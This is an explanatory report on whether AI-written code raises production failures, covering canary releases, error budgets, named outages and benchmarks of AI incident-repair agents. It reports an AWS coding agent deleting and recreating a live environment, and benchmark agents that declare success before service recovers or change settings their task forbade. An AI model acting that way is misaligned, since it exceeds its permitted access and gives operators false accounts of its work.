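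Most of this debate is about rates, but the people who repair a service have to deal with the total number of failures:

**failed deployments = deployments × change failure rate**

Suppose the online shop makes 100 deployments a month and 5% of them fail. AI helps it increase deployments to 135, and the failure rate rises slightly to 6%:

| | Deployments a month | Change failure rate | Failed deployments a month |
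|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| More deployments, same rate | 135 | 5% | 6.75 |
| More deployments, higher rate | 135 | 6% | 8.1 |

The failure rate has risen by only one percentage point, but the number of failed deployments has risen by 62%. The extra deployments account for more of this increase than the higher rate does, since they alone would have raised failures by 35%.

The shop would also struggle to prove that its failure rate had changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 6% with the usual statistical test, it would need records of about 8,000 deployments from before the rise and as many from after it. At 135 deployments a month, collecting the second set alone would take five years. To detect the increase in the monthly number of failures, it would need only about 11 months of records from each period. A manager who watches only the rate could therefore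 report for years that AI had made no measurable difference, even though the engineers on call were handling three more failures every month.

If each failure takes four hours to repair, as in DORA's sample calculation, the shop's monthly disruption rises from 20 hours to more than 32. To get back to 20 hours without reducing the number of failures, the shop would have to repair each one in about two and a half hours. In DORA's 2025 survey, 43.5% of respondents said they usually took a day or longer to restore service, and 21.3% said they usually restored it within an hour.

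## Which production incidents have been traced to AI-written code?

Counts of failed releases don't show whether AI wrote the code that failed. To find out, somebody has to trace an individual failure back to a particular change. People use "AI outage" for three different kinds of event. In the first, AI-written code passes its checks but fails after release, as when the online shop's new discount function overcharges customers. In the second, an agent with access to a live system damages it directly, for example by deleting the shop's order database when asked to tidy up old records. In the third, people blame AI for an outage without evidence that it was involved.

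Only failures of released AI-written code are direct evidence of where teams find code defects. When an AI agent deletes a database, the team's own code may be sound, and reviewing it more carefully would not have saved the data.

Confirmed public cases of AI-written code causing an outage are hard to find. People have linked outages at Amazon and Microsoft to AI, but both companies deny that AI was the cause. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that AI-generated commits had caused outages, so such failures probably happen, but nobody outside the engineer's unnamed company can check the details.

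### An agent with too much access

In December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran, according to a Reuters summary of a Financial Times story that cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. The interruption lasted 13 hours.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. Somebody had misconfigured a role, the set of permissions that controls what a user or tool may do. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the company said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Afterwards Amazon added several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production.

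These accounts could both be right. Amazon's reply doesn't mention the deletion, and a permissions mistake would not contradict the newspaper's story. The permissions would have made the deletion possible, and the agent would have carried it out. Amazon also called AI's involvement a coincidence, arguing that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. That doesn't show it is equally likely, which would require comparing how often agents and engineers with similar access do this kind of damage.

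Amazon describes the interruption as brief without giving its length, so the 13-hour figure depends on the newspaper's sources. Amazon also doesn't explain how it noticed the problem. It received no customer inquiries, so complaints were probably not the first warning. The Financial Times reported a second outage involving AI tools, but there is too little information about it to draw conclusions. In its public reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", while the narrower statement in The Decoder was that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service".

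The Cost Explorer incident was a failure of access control. A canary release limits the harm from a bad new version of the software, but it doesn't protect against an agent that is allowed to delete the system the software runs on.

### Outages on Amazon's shopping site

A few months later, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that during one of them, shoppers could not check out, see their account information or look up prices for about six hours. Amazon attributed that outage to a "software code deployment", according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The failure therefore came from released code, but it is unclear whether AI wrote any of it.

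A briefing note for an internal Amazon meeting, in a version seen by the Financial Times, described a recent "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics. The reference to AI was removed before the meeting. Amazon responded that none of the outages discussed involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool. In that outage, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

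Both statements could be true. "AI-assisted changes" is a broader term than AI-written code, and could include a setting that an engineer changed by hand on an agent's advice. The statements also cover different periods. The briefing note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's denial concerns outages over about a week and leaves open whether AI-written code contributed to the earlier incidents.

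The deleted reference is weak evidence either way. Managers may have removed it to protect the company's AI programme, or because they couldn't support the claim. The note was written to prepare for a discussion of what had gone wrong, and was not the result of a finished investigation.

The wiki incident doesn't fit neatly into any of the three groups, because a person made the change and AI supplied a bad reason for it. An engineer who read the old page directly could have made the same mistake, but might also have noticed that the page was years old. A confident answer from an AI tool can hide the age of its source. Roytburg doesn't say which of the four outages this was, so it's unclear how long the recovery took.

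Amazon has since updated its internal guidance. Roytburg, citing CNBC, reports that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible, planned to introduce "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. Both accounts can be true if the extra checks depend on what a change affects, not on whether the engineer used AI tools. After the Kiro incident too, Amazon made it harder for risky changes to reach a live system, rather than relying only on faster recovery.

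### The November 2026 outages

Within about a week in November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott, United Airlines and two US government agencies. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the US government saw "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or the work of criminals. The companies had no evidence of a cyberattack. Headlines such as *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) nevertheless connected the outages with AI.

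The official denials don't establish who or what wrote the software involved. JPMorgan blamed a software bug and Apple blamed an internal update, but people, AI or both could have written the code in either case. Without more information, these outages can't count as failures of AI-written code or as evidence that human-written code is just as bad.

The timing is also weak evidence. If outages of this size happened independently at an average of three a week, a week with seven or more would occur by chance nearly twice a year. At an average of two a week, it would occur only about once every four years. Both averages are hypothetical, and without the real one it is hard to tell how surprising the cluster was. Journalists also report small faults more readily after a big one, and the sign-in problems at Marriott might otherwise have attracted little notice.

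AI was indirectly connected to the outage at the National Security Agency, where an internal network for classified communications went offline. The agency described the work as scheduled maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the outage to security patches for PHP, a programming language behind many websites. AI had recently helped find vulnerabilities in PHP, and some systems did not restart properly after engineers installed the patches.

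In this case, AI's role was to find old vulnerabilities, which led to urgent changes. In the identity for escaped defects, this raised the number of changes, and such an increase can harm an organisation even if AI writes none of its code.

### Microsoft's hidden fault

Microsoft's outage is much better documented, because the company published a preliminary report on 15 November and a final one on 20 November. In July 2026, Microsoft deployed a Windows fix built for its gateway servers, which pass users' connections to Exchange Online (its email service) and other Microsoft 365 products. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, explains that the fix had passed load testing and then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

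The fix contained a defect that caused lock contention, in which tasks wait for a lock that lets only one of them change shared data at a time. Under heavy load, the waiting exhausted the servers' processors and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. Microsoft had focused its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores, so it missed the problem.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to this defect combined with three conditions that would normally have been harmless. Some servers were out of service, traffic from the chat and meeting product Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. The preliminary report said an unrelated fault had taken the servers out of service, but the final version attributed this to planned maintenance. Since Microsoft's own explanation changed within days, attributions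 made in the first hours of an outage deserve little trust.

When a server stopped responding, the system moved its traffic to the remaining servers, which then failed in the same way. According to the preliminary report, nearly 14% of capacity was already out of service. If 100 equal servers normally share the load and 14 are out, each of the other 86 has to handle about 16% more. If 80 are out, each of the remaining 20 has to handle five times its normal load.

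The table combines times from Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), which summarises the preliminary report, and 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), which follows the final one:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Microsoft deploys the fix with the hidden defect |
| 12 November, about 01:20 | Teams traffic moves to the gateways that Exchange Online uses |
| 12 November, 16:20 | Users begin to lose access |
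| Less than two hours later | More than 80% of the servers have stopped responding |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers start to install a repair |
| 13 November, 14:17 | Webmail works normally again worldwide |
| 13 November, 16:10 | The impact on users ends |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

Microsoft easily noticed that something was wrong, though it first notified customers about 20 minutes after the widespread disruption began. But fifteen hours passed before engineers began to install the repair, and users had problems for almost nine hours after that. Restarted servers failed again because the waiting traffic overwhelmed them.

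Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president, said that "normal rollback, flighting, and feature flags" could not quickly undo a change that was several months old. Flighting is Microsoft's term for releasing a change to a limited group first. These methods work best when a failure appears soon after the release that caused it. Engineers instead had to write a new update that restored the affected Windows code's earlier behaviour.

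Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) quotes the news site Neowin's summary of the final report. Businesses eventually received all their queued email, but some messages to personal mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days expired, and the senders got failure notices. Microsoft plans to improve its automatic outage notices by the end of 2026. *Microsoft Declared "Code Red" Alert After Historic Service Outage* (Giret, 2026) reports that the company also wants to be able to address major outages within an hour.

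Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that Microsoft said the outage did not come from "AI / agents". The phrase could mean that no AI system was operating the servers, that AI had not written the July fix, or both. On the available evidence, the outage should not be counted as a failure of AI-written code. It is still a clear example of a defect that reached production and surfaced there only months later, when the usual ways of containing a bad release no longer worked well.

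### What Undo's survey measured

The largest figure for AI-related incidents comes from Undo, which sells debugging tools. It surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of them had had a production incident or outage "linked to" their organisation's use of AI coding tools in the previous six months. More than nine in ten had seen serious defects, poorly optimised code or faults missed by tests reach production.

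The headline replaces "linked to" with "causes", which the survey can't support. A respondent could reasonably answer yes if AI had written the faulty line, if an agent had deleted something, if an engineer had taken bad advice from a chatbot, or if AI had merely written some of the code in the failed release. So the 81% mixes escaped defects with other kinds of damage and possibly with coincidences.

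A high figure would also be likely even if AI-written code were no worse than human code. The share of companies with at least one incident that involves AI-written code is:

**share of companies = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Here *p* is the chance that an incident involves AI-written code, and *n* is the number of incidents per company. Suppose AI writes a quarter of all changes and causes a quarter of all incidents, and each company has six incidents in six months. Then about 82% of companies (1 − 0.75⁶) will have at least one incident involving AI-written code. This nearly matches Undo's result, even though the example assumes that AI-written changes fail no more often than others.

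These numbers are invented, so the match shows only that the 81% is consistent with AI adding no extra risk as well as with AI adding a great deal. It doesn't show that AI code is safe. If Undo had asked about incidents linked to human-written code, nearly every respondent would probably have said yes. A larger survey wouldn't solve this, because the uncertainty comes from the question, and with 300 answers the margin of sampling error is only about four percentage points.

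Leaders may not know the cause either. In the same survey, 93% reported that an AI hallucination, a confident but false answer, had led to a wrong diagnosis of an issue's root cause. If teams rely on AI to investigate outages and it sometimes misleads them, some of their reports about which outages AI caused will be wrong.

InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) notes that an independent research firm, Coleman Parkes, ran the survey on behalf of Undo, which specialises in AI-powered root-cause analysis. Undo therefore has a commercial interest in the subject. The respondents' companies develop mission-critical software on complex codebases, where faults may be more likely and more serious than elsewhere. The survey is reasonable evidence that many leaders at such companies associate recent incidents with AI tools, but it does not reliably show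 how often AI-written code causes them.

The leaders also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their engineers fully understand it. Such code can still work well, but when it fails, the on-call engineer has to learn how it works during the outage.

### What incident reports would need to record

Arguments about whether AI or a person caused an outage often miss that both can contribute. The Cost Explorer incident apparently needed an engineer's excessive permissions as well as an agent's action. A useful incident report would record each contribution separately:

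| What to record | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| The change that caused the failure and the date of its deployment | Whether a new release failed or an old defect surfaced |
| Who or what wrote the faulty lines, including the AI tool and its version | Whether AI-written code was at fault |
| Any action an agent took on the live system, and its permissions | Whether there was a code defect at all |
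| The checks that the change passed, and why they missed the fault | Whether better pre-release checks could have stopped it |
| When the harm began, when somebody noticed and when service returned | How well production monitoring and recovery worked |
| Any data or money that the organisation could not recover | Whether recovery undid the harm |

Teams would have to record authorship when they write the code. The faulty change was more than three months old by the time of Microsoft's outage, and few engineers could remember which lines an assistant had suggested that long ago. An automatic label on each commit would help, as it does in Georgia Tech's work on vulnerabilities. The label should allow for shared authorship, because people often edit AI drafts.

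Even perfect records of incidents would not be enough without records of the changes that caused no trouble. The useful comparison is between two rates:

**relative rate = (AI-caused incidents ÷ AI-written changes) ÷ (other incidents ÷ other changes)**

Here an AI-caused incident means one caused by a fault in an AI-written change. Suppose the online shop makes 1,000 changes in a year and has 20 incidents, 12 of them from AI-written changes. If AI wrote 600 of the changes, 2% of them caused an incident, the same as for the other 400, so the relative rate (the AI rate divided by the rate for other changes) is 1. If AI wrote only 400, its rate is 3% against about 1.3%, and the relative rate is 2.25. Someone who saw only news reports of the 12 incidents couldn't tell which case was true.

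A single company would still have trouble drawing a firm conclusion. With only 20 incidents, the margin of error around that 2.25 is about 0.9 to 5.5, so chance could explain the difference. Several companies would need to combine their records, using the same definition of an incident. They would also need to compare similar kinds of changes, because developers choose which jobs to give to AI.

Companies also have reasons not to publish such records. Amazon sells Kiro and Microsoft sells Copilot, so each would hurt its business by announcing that its own AI had caused an outage. Their denials may well be accurate, but outsiders can't check them unless the companies release the history of the change along with the explanation.

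## How does production monitoring catch and contain a faulty release?

Microsoft's engineers could not quickly undo the defect behind the November outage because it had been live for more than three months. To avoid this, teams that rely on production monitoring first release each change to a small share of traffic, where a fault should show up within minutes, and keep the old version running so that it can take over.

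### A guarded release, step by step

Suppose the online shop is ready to release the feature that lets customers combine two discount codes. Before deploying it, the developers instrument the code, adding instructions that make it emit data about what it does. Logs record single events, such as a failed checkout and the reason for it. Metrics track numbers over time, such as the share of checkouts that fail each minute. Traces follow one request through every service that handles it, and might show that a slow checkout spent two seconds waiting for a database. Engineers typically use metrics to detect a problem, traces to locate it, and logs to find out what happened.

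In a survey of 200 American technology managers for New Relic, which sells observability software, 78% said their teams frequently or always prompt AI tools to add logs, traces and metrics to new code. The habit is sensible, but the resulting monitoring has the same weakness as tests written by the code's author. An agent that wrongly treats a discount larger than the price as valid won't add a count of negative totals.

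The shop then deploys the code behind a feature flag, with the flag off. Developers can turn the flag on for staff, then for a small group of customers (O'Reilly's *Deployment and Release* gives 5% as an example), and turn it off again without deploying anything. Meta's *rapid release at massive scale* describes engineers turning the flag off when they find a problem, instead of returning to an earlier version or writing a fix. But a flag protects only against faults in the code behind it. If the same release also updates a shared library, every customer gets the new library even if the flag is off.

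A canary release covers the whole new version. The shop installs it on a few servers and sends them 1% of traffic, while everyone else stays on the old version. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, guidance for users of a deployment tool, recommends starting a second small group of servers with the old version at the same time, sending it the same amount and type of traffic, and comparing the canary with that group. Yesterday's figures are a poor comparison because customers behave differently from one day to the next. The servers already running the old version are a better one, but they have been up for days, and a freshly started server may be slower simply because its caches are empty.

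The engineers also have to choose what to measure. Google's *Canarying Releases* recommends the few metrics that most clearly reflect harm to users, perhaps a dozen at most. Failed requests and slow responses are good choices, while a rise in processor use may not affect users. Each extra metric adds another chance of a false alarm. If a canary has 12 independent metrics and each gives a false alarm 1% of the time, about 11% of good releases will fail at least one.

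Monitoring must also track each version's errors separately. In Google's example, a new version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of traffic. The service's overall error rate is then 1%, which may look like normal variation.

If the canary does no worse than the old version, the company widens the release in stages. Meta's account describes going from 2% of production to 100%. If the canary does worse, the deployment system sends the canary's traffic back to the old version, ideally without waiting for a person.

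Some faults appear only after everyone has the new version. An alert then pages the on-call engineer, who first limits the harm, usually by turning off the flag or rolling back, and then looks for the cause. A developer writes a fix, which goes through the same stages as any other release. The team reviews the incident to work out why its checks missed the fault, and adds a test, metric or alert that would catch it next time.

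### What a 1% canary can detect

Suppose the shop handles 100,000 requests a minute. A 1% canary would receive 10,000 requests in ten minutes. If 0.1% of requests normally fail, about 10 of those would fail. A fault that raises the error rate to 0.3% would produce about 30 errors. If errors occur independently, chance alone would produce 30 or more in only about one in four million canaries, so this fault is easy to detect. Customers would see about 20 extra errors during the canary, compared with about 2,000 if the release had gone to everyone for the same ten minutes.

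Smaller faults are harder to detect. The table shows what happens if the shop rolls back whenever a canary produces 20 or more errors:

| Error rate of the new version | Expected errors | Chance of a rollback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (no fault) | 10 | 0.3% |
| 0.15% | 15 | 12% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 53% |
| 0.3% | 30 | 98% |

The shop would miss nearly half of the releases that double its error rate. If it rolled back at 15 errors instead, it would catch about 90% of them but also reject 8% of its good releases. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* accordingly presents a 1% canary as a way to find obvious harm, such as five times as many crashes, rather than subtle changes.

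Rare faults are a different problem. If a fault strikes one request in 100,000, the chance that it appears at all among the canary's 10,000 requests is:

**1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%**

When all customers have the new version, the same fault occurs about once a minute. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the shop would need to send the canary about 300,000 requests, which takes five hours at 1% of traffic. The engineers would then have to pick out around three failures caused by the fault from about 300 ordinary ones. That is realistic if the fault produces a new kind of crash, but not if it looks like any other declined payment.

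A small canary can also hide faults that depend on total load. If the new code sends twice as many queries to a shared database, a 1% canary adds only 1% to the database's work, but a full release doubles it. This is a good reason to widen a release in several stages, with at least some of them at a busy time of day.

### Error budgets as stopping rules

A canary shows whether a new version is worse than the old one. To decide how much failure is acceptable overall, teams set a service-level objective, a target for how well the service should work. The shop might aim for 99.8% of requests to succeed over 30 days. The remaining 0.2% is its error budget, the amount of failure it will accept.

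At 100,000 requests a minute, the shop handles 4.32 billion requests in 30 days, so its budget is 8.64 million failures. The usual error rate of 0.1% uses up half of that. The table shows how long the other half would last if the shop released a bad version and nobody stopped it:

| Faulty release | Extra failures a minute | Time until the budget runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of requests fail, all traffic | 19,900 | 3.6 hours |
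| 20% of requests fail, 1% canary | 199 | 15 days |
| 0.3% of requests fail, all traffic | 200 | 15 days |

Teams can use the objective to halt any rollout that noticeably lowers the service's success rate. They can also use the budget to limit later releases. A common rule is that a team that has used up its budget releases no new features until the service is reliable again. Google advises teams to release as fast as possible while still meeting the target. Under the budget rule, a team whose AI tools double its number of bad releases has to slow down, whatever its change failure rate.

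A budget can't replace a canary. A ten-minute canary would almost certainly catch the fault in the last row of the table, but that fault would run for two weeks if the budget were the only check.

The budget catches gradual increases in errors that canaries miss. Suppose five releases in a row each add 0.02 percentage points to the error rate. Each canary would produce about two more errors than the version before it, which nobody would notice. Together, the releases would raise the error rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, leaving none of the shop's budget for accidents. Google likewise recommends checking a canary against fixed targets as well as against the old version, partly because the two versions share databases and networks, so a bad canary can slow both down equally.

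Error budgets are based on the assumption that all failures are equally bad and that customers will get over them. Google notes that its calculation covers only availability, not incidents such as data leaks.

### What Google, Meta and others have measured

In Google's experience, new program versions or configurations trigger most incidents, so release is the right time for a safeguard. There is less evidence on how many incidents such a safeguard prevents.

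Meta has published the most detailed recent account. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes Service Health Checker, a system that every code and configuration change must pass on its way into production. Each check consists of a metric, a rule for passing and a list of the release stages where it applies. The rule can be a fixed limit or a comparison between servers with the change and servers without it. Comparisons are better at finding slow deterioration because daily and weekly swings in traffic affect both groups. When a check fails, most of Meta's deployment systems roll back the change automatically, and some pause and call an engineer.

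False alarms were the main problem. They delayed good releases, and engineers stopped investigating checks that often raised them. Checks also went out of date as the services around them changed. KL and colleagues began labeling each alarm as true or false, partly by looking at whether engineers had released the same change again after a rollback. They also built a tool to test new rules on 30 days of past data. In one year, the false-positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 failed checks and found that the reported rate was only slightly too low.

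A low false-alarm rate doesn't show how many faults a check misses, since a check that never flags anything also raises no false alarms. KL and colleagues write that the system prevents a significant number of incidents a year, all from changes that had passed every test before merging, but they don't say how many.

Google Cloud's *Canary analysis* cites an estimate from the navigation app Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. That is a substantial share, but other safeguards have to deal with the rest. The figure is an estimate because nobody knows how bad a prevented outage would have been. A company could find out by releasing a random selection of the versions that failed their canary checks, but few would expose customers to that risk.

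Automatic release is nonetheless routine at large companies. *Conveyor* (2023) reports that 97% of Meta's deployment pipelines for services in containers (self-contained software packages) release with no manual step. More than half release every change as soon as it passes automated tests. These pipelines still run tests before release.

CloudKitchens, which runs kitchens for delivery restaurants, links its use of canaries to AI. Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that over 80% of the company's service releases go through a canary. They had not yet seen code quality fall, which they credit to careful human inspection, but they want a lighter safeguard in place in case the trend towards AI-written code continues.

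### The case for relying on production

In RunLLM's *The Code Nobody Read Is Already in Production*, Ben Sigelman predicts that production will become the main place to judge whether software is correct. He argues that engineers have to watch AI-written code run because nobody may know why it works the way it does, whereas somebody usually did when people wrote the code. Test environments aren't enough, because they reproduce only what their builders anticipated. They leave out the full workload, including the way requests compete with one another and change what is in the caches. And since AI makes code easy to rewrite, a team loses little by trying a version on live traffic and discarding it. Sigelman expects that two years from now, many applications will be running several differently written copies of the same software at once.

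Sigelman has spent his career on such tools. He helped create Google's Dapper and Monarch monitoring systems and OpenTelemetry, a common standard for observability data, and he co-founded the observability company Lightstep. RunLLM is also a vendor, and it concludes in its article that on-call engineers need different tooling.

He is right about the workload. Microsoft's load tests missed the defect behind the November outage, and a reviewer reading a function can't see how many copies of it will be waiting for the same lock under heavy load. In New Relic's survey, which also fits his argument, 94% of managers rated AI-written code above human code at review, yet 78% reported a spike in production incidents tied to AI code. These figures are weak evidence about causes, because "tied to" is as vague as "linked to" was in Undo's survey.

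Sigelman goes too far, though, when he calls it "academically ridiculous" to judge code correct or incorrect without considering its workload. His point holds for speed and capacity, but a discount that leaves the shop owing its customer money is wrong at any level of traffic, and a single test can show it. RunLLM also argues that AI-written code must be escaping careful review, because otherwise the bottleneck would have moved to the reviewers. Much of the bottleneck did move to reviewers at the firms Chen and Stratton studied. Sigelman himself expects testing before release to become stricter.

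Trying more versions in production also leaves less time to watch each one. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries make it hard to tell which change caused a problem. If the shop makes 20 releases in an eight-hour day, each canary can run for 24 minutes, but if it makes eight times as many, each can run for three. A three-minute canary with 1% of traffic receives 3,000 requests, which should produce three errors from a sound version and nine from one with triple the error rate. With a rule that gives about as many false alarms as before, the shop would catch 54% of such faults, down from 98%.

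The shop could get back to 10,000 requests by sending the canary 3.3% of traffic, but a memory leak that takes 20 minutes to cause trouble would still go unnoticed. The shop could also put several changes into each release, but that would make the cause of a failure harder to find.

Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the observability company Honeycomb, favours building systems that can adapt to failures, with fast feedback from production, over trying to prevent every failure, because agents are unpredictable. She is also concerned about the strain on reviewers, warning that people who review code all day get tired and start approving everything. LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026) reports that Honeycomb had about twice as many pull requests as a year earlier, with only about 40% more engineers. The company's security controls require a person to review every change, and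 a large backlog was building up.

Honeycomb sells the tools for this approach, but Fong-Jones acknowledges its limits. She asks whether companies that now expect features overnight are relaxing their error budgets and objectives. A team that raises its budget whenever it runs out no longer has a stopping rule. She also describes slow losses of quality that never appear as errors or delays.

Engineers can test a release on real traffic without testing it on real users. Google describes copying live requests to a second system and discarding its answers. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method at Meta, used in the system that recommends posts and videos. Before a change goes live, engineers replay the same recorded requests to the old and new versions of a service. Some of the calls these versions make still go to live services, so the results are realistic.

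This realism carries some of production's risks. Meta's engineers had changed how a ranking service handled requests that took too long. The change passed its checks despite a defect that crashed the server if a request timed out while a background task was still using its data. Ordinary traffic rarely produced that timing, but a later replay experiment produced it repeatedly, and servers in the shared ranking service began to crash. Engineers soon saw which service was failing but took longer to identify the experiment responsible.

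Meta now sends replayed traffic to separate copies of live services where it can, and limits or monitors that traffic elsewhere. Over 90 days, servers in the copies of ranking services stopped abnormally more than 200,000 times without directly affecting the servers that handle users' requests.

A smaller company may not be able to afford this, and some traffic is dangerous to imitate. Google gives the example of artificial requests to a billing system, which might charge real credit cards. The online shop could safely replay searches, but not payments. Even so, Meta's system shows that teams can find some load-dependent faults before any customer uses the new version.

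### AI agents that diagnose and repair incidents

If a fault gets past the canary, the harm depends on how quickly somebody deals with it. When a new release has just failed, a team can roll it back without diagnosing the fault, so AI agents help least then. They could help more with faults like Microsoft's, where rolling back is no longer practical.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 90 failures in live test systems. The agents could search metrics, logs and traces, and change the system. An AI model graded each written diagnosis against a checklist, while programs checked whether the system had recovered. Depending on the agent and model, 38–73% of diagnoses were correct and 40–79% of repairs worked.

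The best agent, Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6, got both right in 61% of runs when there were no distracting minor faults. The rate was only 28% on types of failure that earlier benchmarks hadn't covered. One of these was a disk that sometimes failed to return data. Two agents had three attempts each, and neither checked the disk in any of them.

Agents also restored service in 22–62% of the cases they had misdiagnosed, by recognising a familiar symptom or by trying one thing after another. This helps during an outage, but the incident review may then start from a false explanation. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), an analysis of 5,000 diagnosis runs, found that even when agents named the right faulty service, they often gave an incomplete account of how the fault had spread.

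Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, an hour each to repair 20 failures in business applications while traffic continued. To pass, the agent had to restore normal service, make a lasting repair, and leave everything outside its task alone. The best configuration passed 64.3% of the time.

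The agents usually identified the right actions. They took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes, and in 55% of runs they carried out every step of the reference solution. Only 59% of those runs passed. About half of the others failed only because the agent declared success before the service had recovered, for example while it was still working through a backlog. Most of the remaining runs broke a safety rule, often because the agent kept adjusting a system it had already repaired. Letting the models reason for longer raised the pass rate only from 39% to 44% and more than doubled the cost.

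Teams could require an agent to leave a repair unchanged and keep the incident open until the service has met its objective for some time. They already apply this sort of stopping rule to releases.

Real incidents can also overlap. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) introduced about 60 faults into a running system in an hour, some through code changes that had passed unit tests. The best agent scored 41.3 out of 100, mainly for grouping alerts and finding causes. A simple rule-based program came second with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active, and several left users worse off than if nobody had intervened.

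The 2.4% figure understates agents' ability. The benchmark removed each fault after four to twelve minutes, but even the fastest method had a median repair time of almost seven minutes. About six faults were active at any time, and the researchers used cheaper models to keep each run under $8. When runs had only five faults, one agent handled 16.7% of them from start to finish, compared with none in the full test.

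There is little evidence on how people would do in the same tests. Fu and colleagues cite one comparison, on database failures, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of cases and the best automated method safely repaired 17.9%.

Companies report better results from their own operations. *Bian Que* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that watch new releases, look for risks and diagnose alerts for the shopping search engine of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. Alert volume fell by 75%, engineers confirmed 80% of the diagnoses, and the average time to resolve a problem fell by more than half. The researchers compared six months of use with the month before, so a quieter season or other improvements could explain part of the gain. For much the same reason, Google warns against judging canary releases by before-and-after comparisons.

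These agents also work on familiar types of incident. Kuaishou's agents receive data and advice selected for each type of event. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) reports that automation repaired network incidents about a hundred times faster than people did, but only for types of incident that engineers already understood well.

Inside a company, limited access can hold an agent back more than faulty reasoning does. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) followed Claude Code through a series of real incidents at a large technology company. Security controls kept the agent out of production, so an engineer had to search the logs and query the database for it. In four of the incidents the agent also reasoned wrongly, and each time, correcting the mistake required evidence from production.

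More access would help an agent diagnose faults, but it also increases the damage the agent can do. In 23% of the failed runs in *Incident-Arena*, the agent had changed a setting that its task did not permit it to change, and Amazon's Cost Explorer interruption involved an engineer with broader permissions than expected. A team can let the agent read widely, with customers' private data removed, but limit its changes to ones that are easy to reverse, such as turning off a feature flag.

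## Which defects does production monitoring miss or catch too late?

Canary releases, alerts and quick repairs work only if a defect shows up in the data a team watches, and only if stopping the defect also ends the harm. Many defects fail one of these conditions, and some fail both. How far a team can rely on monitoring for a given defect depends on whether it emits a signal, whether the team can limit how many people it reaches, and whether the team can undo the harm. The table gives typical answers for a web service like the online shop:

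| Defect | Does it emit a signal? | Can the team limit exposure? | Can the team undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Yes, within seconds | Yes | Mostly, since customers can try again |
| Slowdown | Yes, if the team measures the slowest requests | Mostly, but some appear only at full load | Mostly |
| Wrong calculation | No, the request succeeds | Only once somebody notices | Often, if the records are good |
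| Data corruption | Seldom at first | Poorly, because versions share a database | Sometimes, from backups |
| Privacy leak | Seldom | Partly | No |
| Exploitable vulnerability | Not before an attack, and often not during one | Poorly, because the attacker chooses the target | No, if data has gone |
| Rare fault | Yes, but perhaps months later | Poorly, because a canary is too short | Depends on what fails |

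Production monitoring works best for crashes. If an online shop's new code for calculating discounts divides by the number of items in the basket, an empty basket makes it divide by zero. The team sees the errors and rolls back the change, and the shop loses only a few orders.

A slowdown is nearly as easy to contain, provided the team tracks the slowest responses as well as the average. Suppose the new code queries the database once for every item in the basket, where the old code made a single query. Most customers have three items and notice nothing. If the 1% with very large baskets now wait five seconds instead of a tenth of a second, the average response time rises only from 0.1 to 0.15 seconds. The team may miss that rise on a chart of the average, but it will see the five-second waits on a chart of the slowest 1% of responses.

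A wrong calculation produces no error. Suppose a customer uses two 20% codes on a £100 order, and the shop intends the second code to apply to the remainder, for a price of £64. Code that adds the percentages charges £60, and the server reports a success. If one order in a hundred is like this, the average discount rises by four pence, far less than it varies from day to day. To catch the mistake, the shop would need a separate check, such as recalculating a sample of orders every night from its written discount rules.

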